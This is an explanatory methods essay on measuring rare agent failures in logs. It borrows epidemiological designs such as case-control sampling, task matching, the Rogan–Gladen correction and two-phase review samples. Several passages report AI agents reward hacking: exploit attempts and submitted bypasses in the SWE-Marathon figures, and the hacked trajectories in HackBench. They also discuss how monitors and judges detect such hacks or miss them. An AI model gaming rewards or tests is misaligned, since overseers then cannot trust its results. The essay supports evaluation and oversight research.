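The first two rows of the table correspond to standard designs. Drawing controls from safe runs, as in the case–control sample described earlier, gives an odds ratio. A case–cohort study draws controls at random from the whole population, including people who later became cases, and gives a risk ratio.

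The choice of controls makes little difference for rare events such as unsafe actions, but it matters much more for task failure, which affects 40% of runs. Long runs are 1.91 times as likely to fail as short ones, and drawing controls from all runs gives this figure. Drawing controls only from passed runs gives an odds ratio of 3.27, which is correct as an odds ratio but doesn't mean that long runs are about three times as likely to fail.

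A random sample of 800 runs from the corpus would include about 16 unsafe ones. These runs stay among the controls because removing them would turn the design back into a classic case–control study.

Another option is to choose controls at the moment each case occurs, from those still at risk (Knol, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2008, *What Do Case-Control Studies Estimate?*). This gives a rate ratio, which compares how often cases occur per unit of time. The method suits features that change during a run. Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action at step 40 after seeing six error messages. The fair comparison is with the number of error messages that runs still going at step 40 had produced by then, because runs that ended at step 15 had less time to produce any.

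Time also complicates the long-run example, since a long run has more steps at which something can go wrong. If long runs had three times as many steps on average, and each unsafe run contained one unsafe action, unsafe actions would be about 22% less frequent per step in long runs (2.33 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.78). A long run would still be more likely to be unsafe, so a study should state whether it reports risk per run or per step.

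Knol and colleagues reviewed 150 published epidemiological studies and found that 90% reported an odds ratio, usually without discussing what it estimated. Only four studies mentioned the assumption that the disease is rare, and none of those four needed the assumption.

### Recovering a rate from a case–control sample

A researcher can still estimate the prevalence of unsafe runs from the earlier case–control sample of 200 unsafe and 200 safe runs if they know the sampling fractions, which are the share of all unsafe runs (f1) and the share of all safe runs (f0) that entered the sample.

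A logistic model shows what the fractions do. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that a run is unsafe, as an intercept plus an amount for each feature:

log odds of unsafe = intercept + coefficient × (1 if the run is long, 0 if short)

Sampling multiplies the odds by f1 ÷ f0 for long and short runs alike. On a logarithmic scale this adds the same amount to both, so the intercept changes and the coefficient does not. The correction is

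true intercept = sample intercept − ln(f1 ÷ f0)

In this sample, f1 is 1 and f0 is 200 ÷ 9,800, so f1 ÷ f0 is 49 and its logarithm is 3.89. The sample should contain 100 short unsafe runs and about 141 short safe ones, which gives an intercept of −0.34. Subtracting 3.89 gives −4.23, which corresponds to a probability of 1.43%, the true rate for short runs. Adding the coefficient of 0.87 for long runs gives a probability of 3.33%, also the true rate. Without the correction, the model's estimates would be 42% for short runs and 63% for long ones.

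The share of cases is usually the harder fraction to know. If a search found only 160 of the 200 unsafe runs but the researcher assumed it had found them all, both corrected rates would be about a fifth too low. The coefficient would still be right if the search was equally good at finding long and short cases.

*PrefixGuard* documents its sampling well. It sampled 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks, in an order that did not depend on their content. The benchmarks had 365, 2,318, 794 and 469 failed runs in total, so readers can scale the counts for each benchmark up to all of its failed runs. But the sample included no passed runs, and no correction can make up for their absence.

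### Matching by task

The risk ratio of 2.33 is a correct description of the invented corpus, but it doesn't show that length itself has anything to do with unsafe actions. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks are hard and 400 are easy:

| | Unsafe among long runs | Unsafe among short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 84 of 1,400 (6%) | 36 of 600 (6%) |
| Easy tasks | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 64 of 6,400 (1%) |
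| All tasks | 100 of 3,000 (3.3%) | 100 of 7,000 (1.4%) |

Length makes no difference within either group. Long runs look riskier overall only because hard tasks produce both long runs and unsafe actions.

Matching by task removes this confounding. For each unsafe run, the researcher chooses a control from the other attempts at the same task. If the tasks within each group are alike, the 120 unsafe runs on hard tasks are matched with 120 controls, about 84 of them long, and the 80 on easy tasks with 80 controls, about 16 of them long. Half of the controls are then long, as are half of the unsafe runs, so the odds ratio is 1. Matching also accounts for unmeasured features of the task, such as a confusing instruction.

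A matched study can't estimate the effect of whatever it matched on. Runs on hard tasks are six times as likely to be unsafe, but the matched sample contains 120 hard-task cases and 120 hard-task controls because the researcher chose the controls to match the cases. The same goes for anything fixed for each task, such as whether it allows internet access. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992) therefore advises matching only on factors that affect the outcome, need controlling and are not themselves of interest. It adds that researchers can still estimate the effect of a matching factor if they keep its value for everyone they left out. This is easy with a log because it records the task of every run.

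Matching can also leave cases unusable. If all 20 attempts at a task are unsafe, the task has no safe run to serve as a control. In the extreme version of the corpus where all 200 unsafe runs come from 10 tasks, a study matched by task would have no controls for any of them.

Epidemiologists call matching that does harm "overmatching". One form introduces bias by matching on a step between cause and effect. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of oestrogen, which can cause endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining that can lead to cancer. Matching women on hyperplasia would hide much of oestrogen's effect on cancer. Similarly, if tool faults lead to unsafe actions by forcing agents into long series of retries, matching runs on length would hide much of their effect.

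The other form makes a study less precise without biasing it. Matching people on yellow fingers in a study of smoking and lung cancer would pair smokers mostly with other smokers, leaving little difference in smoking to study. Similarly, matching agent runs on tokens used in a study of run length would pair long runs mostly with other long runs.

### Three comparisons of run length

Research on coding agents shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared failed and successful runs by three agents on two versions of the software benchmark SWE-bench, and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. That difference may depend on which runs are compared, so it doesn't by itself show that a longer run is more likely to fail.

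*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) repeated the comparison for 19 agents on 500 tasks. Failed runs were again longer for every agent, by 14% to 112%. It then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which could explain the original finding.

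If a study holds only the task fixed, the successful and failed runs come from different agents, and differences between the agents could explain differences between the runs. Stronger agents may both solve more tasks and take more steps, for instance by testing their work. To rule out both task and agent differences, a study has to compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

### Task difficulty and failure prediction

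In October 2026, a study did this for systems that try to predict, while a run is still going, whether the agent will fail its task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used public collections of repeated attempts:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 |
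| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 |

Researchers usually score such predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The two runs can come from any tasks in the usual pooled version, but in the within-task version both come from the same model's attempts at the same task, so each failed run is compared with matched controls.

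In one of the study's examples, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its within-task AUROC is only 0.50, because all attempts at a task get the same score.

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between

Here w is the share of failed–successful pairs that come from the same model and task, and "between" is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the collections studied, w was at most 0.07%, so a predictor's ability to tell apart attempts at the same task has almost no effect on its pooled score.

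| Information used | Collection | Pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on that task | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns of the run | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

Existing systems had the same weakness. EarlyEval, a released failure predictor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, so that score could only reflect the task. Within tasks, its AUROC was exactly 0.500. The amount of text a run had produced by a given turn predicted failure fairly well in pooled comparisons, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks on one of the Latent Programming Horizons models. This test measured length only in the first ten turns, so a run's final length could still be informative.

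A live predictor, however, can't use a run's final length, because that isn't known until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published system that made predictions a quarter of the way through each run, a point that can't be located without knowing the final length. The system scored 0.630 there, but 0.566 when it made predictions after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

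Prediction within tasks improved as runs went on. Among SWE-agent runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out could explain at most part of the rise in the table. Failures by weaker models were also easier to predict. On LiveClawBench, the weakest of the 17 models had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

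A high pooled score can still help decide which tasks to attempt on a limited budget, but it may not help decide whether to stop a particular run. In simulations that replayed recorded runs from one model, adding early stopping to a good choice of tasks helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

These results concern task failure, and unsafe actions may depend less on the task. The results also come only from model–task pairs with at least one success and one failure, which made up 22% to 41% of pairs, depending on the collection. Even so, anyone who finds a feature that distinguishes unsafe runs from safe ones across a whole benchmark should check that it also does so within tasks before treating it as a warning sign.

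### Synthetic failures and natural controls

Natural cases are sometimes too rare to study, so researchers create synthetic ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether language models can find reward hacking in long records of AI research. It contains 169 trajectories from 13 machine-learning tasks, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with synthetic ones.

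The team had GPT-5.6 Sol screen each trajectory in eight chunks to find natural hacks, and people then checked the results. The team also made synthetic hacks, because agents rarely hacked when told not to and the natural cases covered only a few types. GLM-5.2 inserted commands into a real trajectory to carry out a chosen type of hack, then edited the later outputs that those commands would have changed. Two more models audited each result, and people settled the models' disagreements.

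This design suits HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can identify the exact commands that make up a hack. A typical trajectory has 264 commands, one of which is part of the hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed commands with false alarms. That score is an average over cases that are about three-quarters synthetic, so it may not predict performance on natural hacks.

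All 169 trajectories in HackBench contain a hack, so a researcher who wanted to study what distinguishes hacked runs would have to add controls. If the controls were ordinary honest runs, they would differ from the synthetic cases in more than hacking, because GLM-5.2 edited the synthetic cases. A detector could then score well by recognising the edits.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found this kind of problem in their own data. They planted faults in real agent runs by changing which earlier step a later one relied on. A simple check for traces of the editing detected every fault without testing for the fault itself. In a separate set of agent configurations, a rule that used only the order of the listed permissions identified all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms, because the necessary permission always came first.

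*CatchBench* sets five conditions for using planted faults as evidence. Each fault must match a documented kind of failure, and a check for traces of how it was planted must not find it trivially. Altered and clean runs must look alike apart from the fault. The labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the faults are real. The first version of the planted faults left a trace. A second version removed that trace by changing a value in the run and rebuilding the connections between steps, but it still had not met all five conditions. *CatchBench* therefore treats neither version as evidence about real failures.

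Synthetic cases would be unsuitable for estimating associations even if they couldn't be told apart from natural ones, because researchers choose their features. Suppose a researcher adds 600 synthetic cases to the 200 natural ones in the invented corpus, roughly HackBench's proportions, and puts 80% of the synthetic cases in long runs. The cases now include 580 long runs and 220 short ones. With controls drawn from all runs, the ratio rises from 2.33 to about 6.2, only because of where the researcher put the synthetic cases. Natural cases should therefore be analyzed separately.

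### Whether a complete log makes controls unnecessary

Epidemiologists sample controls because interviewing a whole city is too expensive. A complete log already contains every run, so choosing a few hundred controls from it may seem pointless.

A script can measure some features, such as run length, across a log of 10,000 runs in seconds. For these features, once the unsafe runs are known, the researcher should use the whole log for the comparison. But judging many interesting features, such as whether the agent had noticed a rule before breaking it, requires reading the run. Reading all 10,000 at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

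Labels are much scarcer than runs. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories using behaviour that software could extract. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looked for the step where each error began, but had labels, produced by a language model, for only 96 of its 203 runs. Among the existing datasets that *CatchBench* lists with only human labels, four have between 148 and 204 examples and another has 569.

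Controls let a researcher spend a limited number of labels well. Wacholder and colleagues note that there is usually little to gain from more than four controls per case. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for a feature with the same odds ratio as run length, 2.38, treating the runs as independent:

| Unsafe runs | Safe controls | Trajectories to read | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
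| 200 | 200 | 400 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 1.8 to 3.1 |
| 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1.9 to 3.0 |

Reading the last 9,000 safe runs barely narrows the interval. Finding another 200 unsafe runs in a larger log would narrow it more and require far less reading.

The complete log is still valuable because researchers can use the information in it to choose controls. Epidemiologists call this approach two-stage sampling. They record easily obtained information about everyone, then collect information that takes more work from only a subset, sampling a known fraction of each group. Suppose a researcher reads 200 failed and 200 passed runs as controls for a feature distributed like run length. The feature should appear in about 90 of the failed runs and 40 of the passed ones. Adding these counts without weighting them gives a ratio of 2.08, because failed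 runs are overrepresented. Each failed control represents 20 runs and each passed control represents 30, so the weighted count is 90 × 20 + 40 × 30 = 3,000 runs with the feature, and the ratio returns to 2.33.

If the researcher wants to study several kinds of failure, a random sample of all runs may be the better choice. The same 800 runs can serve as controls for unsafe actions, fabricated results and giving up early, provided whoever reads them checks for all three. The researcher can also use them to estimate how common each failure is, which isn't possible with a sample of only safe runs.

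## Correcting a rate for a judge's mistakes

Reading 10,000 trajectories by hand takes thousands of hours, so a failure rate for a whole log usually comes from a judge. Even a good judge can greatly overstate the rate of a rare failure, because nearly every run is safe and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. Researchers can correct the rate if they know how often the judge flags safe runs and how often it misses failures, but errors in those two figures make the corrected rate less accurate.

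### What a judge reports when failures are rare

The judge in the invented corpus has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 650 runs, of which 160 are unsafe, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. A researcher who counted flags would report an unsafe-action rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

The same judge looks much better on a dataset with more failures:

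| True rate | Runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 0.4% | 5.3% | 6% |

Counting this judge's flags gives the correct rate only when the true rate is 20%, because the false alarms and missed cases then cancel out. The count is too high when the true rate is lower and too low when it is higher. A developer might miss this error after testing the judge on equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, where 94% of its flags would be correct.

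Counting flags also understates changes in the true rate. If a new safeguard halved the unsafe-action rate from 2% to 1%, the share of runs flagged would fall only from 6.5% to 5.75%. The safeguard would seem to have prevented about 12% of unsafe runs instead of half.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical screening has the same problem. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few steps. Every flag is either a detected case or a false alarm, so if p is the true rate,

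flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The term 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of safe runs that the judge flags. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the flag rate expected if every run were safe. The denominator is the judge's chance of flagging an unsafe run minus its chance of flagging a safe one. For the invented corpus, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75, which is the correct 2%. If the judge were equally likely to flag safe and unsafe runs, the denominator would be zero and we couldn't estimate p from the flag rate.

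In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and errors in the two have very different effects. The judge flags 6.5% of runs in every row of this table:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 96% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 94% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 93% | −0.7% |

A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.3 points, but even a ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes it. For small errors, a point of specificity has (1 − p) ÷ p times the effect of a point of sensitivity, which is 49 times here.

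The last row is negative because the judge flagged fewer runs than the assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. The formula can also return more than 100% if the flag rate is higher than the assumed sensitivity. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that such results are inconsistent with the assumed accuracy of the test. If the judge is better than chance and has read the whole log, a negative rate shows that the assumed specificity is too low for that log. Here, a flag rate of 6.5% means that the specificity is at least 93.5%, so the assumed value must have been measured wrongly or on different runs.

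The corrected rate can also be negative by chance in a small sample. If the judge read only 200 random runs from the corpus, it would flag fewer than ten of them about one time in six, and the corrected rate would then be negative even if the specificity were correct. Replacing negative rates with zero makes them look more sensible, but it biases the average across many samples upwards.

### When false alarms make a correction necessary

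Social media companies also measure rare events with imperfect judges. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of daily views going to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a sample of posts, and the company weights the results to represent all views.

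They work out how far label errors distort the result, as a proportion of the true rate:

relative error = false-positive rate ÷ p − (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate)

When p is small, the first term can become very large, while missed cases can never lower the rate by more than 100%. With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is about 90% too high. Even with a sensitivity of 50%, it would be about 50% too high. These error rates are hypothetical because Pinterest keeps its real figures confidential, but the same algebra applies to agent logs.

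Dobi and colleagues therefore choose prompts that minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. The same choice would help in the invented corpus. Suppose a stricter prompt lowered the judge's sensitivity to 60% but raised its specificity to 99.5%. The judge would then flag 169 runs, 120 of them correctly, for an uncorrected rate of 1.7%. This raw count would be much closer to the true number of unsafe runs than the original judge's, even though the stricter judge would miss twice as many of them.

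The stricter judge is also easier to correct. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate, in which SE stands for standard error:

SE(p)² ≈ [SE(flag rate)² + p² × SE(sensitivity)² + (1 − p)² × SE(specificity)²] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose researchers measure sensitivity on 100 unsafe runs and specificity on 500 safe ones, and the judge has read the whole log, so the flag rate has no sampling error. The original judge's corrected rate would be 2%, give or take 2.5 points, at 95% confidence. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. The stricter judge's corrected rate would be 2%, give or take 1.1 points. If the researchers ignored the judge and read 600 random runs themselves, the margin would also be about 1.1 points, so correcting the original judge gives a less precise estimate than not using it.

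Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, because correcting it adds noise and helps little when false positives are very rare. As a rule of thumb, the team corrects the rate once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels is nearly as large as the smallest change they need to detect. The original judge is far over the first limit, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a measured rate of 6.5%. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8% to stay under that limit.

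The first limit considers only false alarms. If the true rate were 2%, a judge that raised no false alarms but missed half of the cases would report 1% and pass easily, so the judge's results also need to be compared with people's. A steady undercount does little harm when tracking changes from week to week, but it would mislead anyone who quotes the rate itself.

The correction also assumes that people's labels are correct. Dobi and colleagues compared a single human reviewer and the majority vote of three against experts' decisions. In one policy area, the majority vote had a sensitivity 3.3 percentage points higher and a false-positive rate 1.9 points lower. In the invented corpus, a 1.9-point error in specificity could make the corrected rate negative or more than double it, depending on the error's direction.

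### Judges tested on easy cases

A judge's accuracy depends on which runs it reads, so accuracy measured on one dataset may be wrong for another. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test for a disease usually finds advanced cases more easily than early ones, and makes more mistakes on people with a similar illness than on healthy volunteers.

The problem is worst when researchers collect cases and controls separately. The cases then tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The paper cites Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 studies, which found that such designs overstated the odds ratio for a positive test about threefold. An overstatement of that size would make a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity look roughly like one with 90% and 96%.

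Dropping uncertain examples also makes a test set too easy. To illustrate this with COVID-19 antibody tests, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* started from a random sample of a population and removed the 241 people with intermediate results on a reference test, leaving 615 who were all clearly positive or clearly negative. Researchers do something similar to a judge's test set if they discard every run that their reviewers disagreed about.

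The invented corpus shows what this does to a corrected rate. As before, half of the unsafe runs are obvious and half are subtle. Suppose 1,000 of the safe runs are borderline, for example because the agent deleted files it had permission to delete.

| | Runs | Flagged by the judge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, obvious | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Unsafe, subtle | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Safe, borderline | 1,000 | 402 | 40.2% |
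| Safe, ordinary | 8,800 | 88 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |

Researchers who tested the judge only on obvious cases and ordinary safe runs would measure a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate would then be 5.6%, which is almost three times the true rate and not much better than the raw 6.5%. If they used only subtle cases and borderline safe runs, perhaps to make the test harder, the corrected rate would be −170%, which is impossible.

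A judge's accuracy, even when measured properly on one log, can give the wrong correction for another. Suppose a second benchmark also has 200 unsafe runs in 10,000, with the same mix of obvious and subtle ones, but 3,000 of its safe runs are borderline. The judge flags each type of run at the same rate as before, but it now flags 14.3% of the whole log. Correcting with the 95% specificity from the first benchmark gives an estimated unsafe rate of 12.5%, although the true rate is still 2%.

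The correction therefore needs unbiased accuracy figures for the particular application, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, describes the correction as unbiased in large samples only if the test's accuracy stays constant. Pinterest's results suggest that a language model's accuracy may vary. Claude Opus 4.6 had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below that of a single human reviewer in one policy area and 2.1 points above it in another. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, which the team had tuned to avoid false positives only in the first area.

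Test sets for agent judges can have the same bias. METR found MALT's natural cases by searching for them, so the set lacks any that the search missed, and about three-quarters of HackBench's cases are synthetic. A judge's score on either set is useful for comparing judges, but using it in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct a rate from a different log would be risky. Dobi and colleagues instead measure their judge's errors on a random subset of the sample used to estimate the rate, which keeps the mix of easy and hard examples the same.

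Test sets are often small, too. The GPT-5 judge that Kirgis and colleagues used to find faulty airline tasks had a specificity of 52%, measured on 25 sound tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 70%. If that judge flagged half of the tasks in another benchmark, the corrected share of faulty tasks would be about 5% at the measured specificity, 32% at the top of the interval, and negative at the bottom.

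### Using only bounds on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases where researchers know roughly, but not exactly, how accurate a judge is. It uses a small set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

Their formulas for large samples show why extra knowledge about the judge is valuable. Suppose people label 500 random runs from the invented corpus and the judge labels all 10,000:

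| Information used | Margin of error around 2% |
|---|---|
| People's 500 labels only | ±1.2 points |
| All labels, with the judge's accuracy estimated from the 500 runs | ±1.1 points |
| All labels, with the judge's accuracy known exactly | ±0.6 points |

The judge's other 9,500 labels hardly help if researchers have to estimate its accuracy from the same 500 runs, though they would help a great deal if researchers already knew its accuracy. But assuming the wrong accuracy biases the estimate, and more data cannot remove that bias. In this example, assuming a specificity one percentage point too low would lower the estimate by about one point.

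Shen and colleagues choose the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all of the observed labels most probable, but they restrict sensitivity and specificity to set bounds. The bounds could come from outside knowledge. In their tests, they used the labels people had given to some of the runs to calculate a 75% credible interval (a range with a 75% probability of containing the true value).

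If the judge flagged 8 of the 10 unsafe runs and 25 of the 490 safe runs among the 500 labelled ones, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 60% and 88% and its false-positive rate between about 4% and 6.5%. These bounds narrow with more labelled runs. They come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no new information about the judge. They mainly keep the estimate from settling on an implausible accuracy when labels are scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical analysis does not cover this reuse of the data.

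Another version of the method allows the judge's accuracy to vary. It groups outputs into strata by how confident the judge was, and estimates a separate failure rate, sensitivity and specificity for each. The overall failure rate is the average across strata, weighted by their size. People can also label more outputs in the strata where the judge seems least certain. Stratifying could reduce spectrum bias if borderline runs mostly end up in the low-confidence stratum. However, it leaves fewer human-identified failures in each stratum. If there were only ten unsafe runs split across three strata, the sensitivity estimate for each would be very imprecise.

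Shen and colleagues tested both versions on real data, estimating how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. Compared with the best existing methods, the basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and the stratified version by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the chatbot. Since these are squared errors, the typical error fell by at most about 5% for the basic version and 16% for the stratified one. The gains were largest when people had labelled few outputs.

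The method did much worse in some simulations of rare failures. In each row below, people labelled 100 outputs and the judge labelled another 10,000. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the last column shows what the binomial formula gives for people's labels alone.

| True rate | Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Average estimate | Typical error | Typical error from counting people's labels |
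|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.9% | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 2% | 99% | 2.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 2% | 70% | 2.6% | 4.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 99% | 1.8% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |

The method is far better than counting people's labels when a failure affects half of all outputs, but far worse when the true rate is 1%, even with an excellent judge. At 1%, the typical error was 7.7 points although the average estimate was under 2%, so a few of the 1,000 simulations must have been very far off. The likely reason is that 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures at that rate, which leaves nothing from which to measure sensitivity. Shen and colleagues warn that the data may barely determine the answer in such cases. For unsafe actions as rare as those in the invented corpus, labelling more runs would probably help more than using a more sophisticated correction.

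### The cut-off as part of the definition

Many judges give each run a score, and researchers choose the score at which a run counts as a failure. Sometimes moving this cut-off only changes how cautious the judge is about flagging the same kind of failure. The original and stricter judges in the invented corpus differ in this way, and the Rogan–Gladen correction brings both of their failure rates back to 2%. But if different scores describe different acts, moving the cut-off changes what the rate measures, and no correction can make the results agree.

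The cheating scores in *SWE-Marathon* are an example of the latter. Reward hacking appears in 13.8% of its 1,300 runs at a cut-off of 0.3, which includes first steps towards an exploit, and in 10.2% at 0.85, which counts only bypasses in the submitted work. The rate is zero if it includes only exploits that earned credit, because none of the 132 runs with a submitted bypass passed. Someone could accurately quote any of these as the benchmark's reward-hacking rate. The 13.8% appears in the study's abstract, where the word "attempt" is easy to miss.

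Only 47 runs scored between the two cut-offs, so the overall rate does not change much. The choice matters more for individual models:

| Model | Runs | Score of at least 0.3 | Score of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
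| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same rate at the lower cut-off, but at the upper one Kimi's rate is more than five times that of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took a first step towards an exploit in nine runs and submitted a bypass in only one of them. GPT-5.5's rate is about 6 times that of Opus 4.7 at the lower cut-off and 52 times at the upper one, although the 52 depends on a single Opus 4.7 run.

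The benchmark's developers treat the 10.2% as a lower bound, since their judge can't detect exploits that leave no trace. That is right only if false alarms are rare, and they did not report a false-positive rate. In the table, only one of the 300 runs by Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M2.7 scored at least 0.85. Even if that run was a false alarm, the false-positive rate for these two models is unlikely to be above about 1.8%. If the same limit holds for the other models, at least 8.5% of all runs contained a submitted bypass. If the judge also catches at least half of such bypasses, the true share is no more than about 20%.

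This range is somewhat too narrow, because it leaves out chance variation in the 10.2% and is based on the models with the fewest flags. It also depends on the judge being no more likely to misread an honest run by GPT-5.5 than one by Opus 4.7, which people could check by reading some of GPT-5.5's 52 flagged runs.

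## Review samples from which a rate can be recovered

To estimate how many failures a judge missed, people have to read some of the runs it did not flag, chosen so that the findings can be scaled up to all the unflagged runs. The usual design is two-phase sampling, the same as the two-stage sampling described earlier for controls, with runs grouped by whether the judge flagged them.

### Weighting each reviewed run

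In the invented corpus, the judge flags 650 runs, including 160 of the 200 unsafe ones, and leaves 9,350 unflagged. Suppose people then read 100 randomly chosen runs from each group.

A flagged run had a 100 in 650 chance of being read, so each one that people read stands for 6.5 runs in the log. An unflagged run had a 100 in 9,350 chance, so each stands for 93.5. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which has the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952, adds up these weights for the cases:

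estimated number of cases = sum of (1 ÷ inclusion probability) over all reviewed cases

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the log | 650 | 9,350 |
| Runs reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Inclusion probability | 15.4% | 1.07% |
| Weight of each reviewed run | 6.5 | 93.5 |
| Cases in the sample, on average | 24.6 | 0.43 |
| Cases after weighting, on average | 160 | 40 |

Dividing the 200 estimated cases by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of 2%. Without the weights, about 25 unsafe runs among 200 would look like a rate of 12.5%.

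The judge's sensitivity and specificity do not appear in the formula. A wrong figure for either can ruin a Rogan–Gladen correction, but here a poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. The variance shows by how much. If W is a group's share of the log, N its size, n the number of its runs that people read and p the share of its runs that are cases, each group contributes approximately

W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N)

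and the variance of the estimated rate is the sum of the two contributions. The last factor falls to zero when people read the whole group. In this example, the standard error is 0.66 points, for a 95% margin of about 1.3 points either way. A simple random sample of 200 runs would have a margin of 1.9 points, and it would take about 430 random runs to match the two-phase design. The unflagged group contributes 85% of the variance, although it contains only a fifth of the cases.

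### Verification bias

The same 200 reviews can also measure the judge's accuracy, but the weights matter just as much. On average, the judge flagged 24.6 of the 25 unsafe runs that people read, which suggests a sensitivity of 98%. After weighting, it flagged 160 of 200 unsafe runs, or 80%. Leaving out the weights makes specificity look too low, at 57% instead of 95%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to have the examination that confirms or rules out the disease. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* gives "ascertainment bias" as another name for it.

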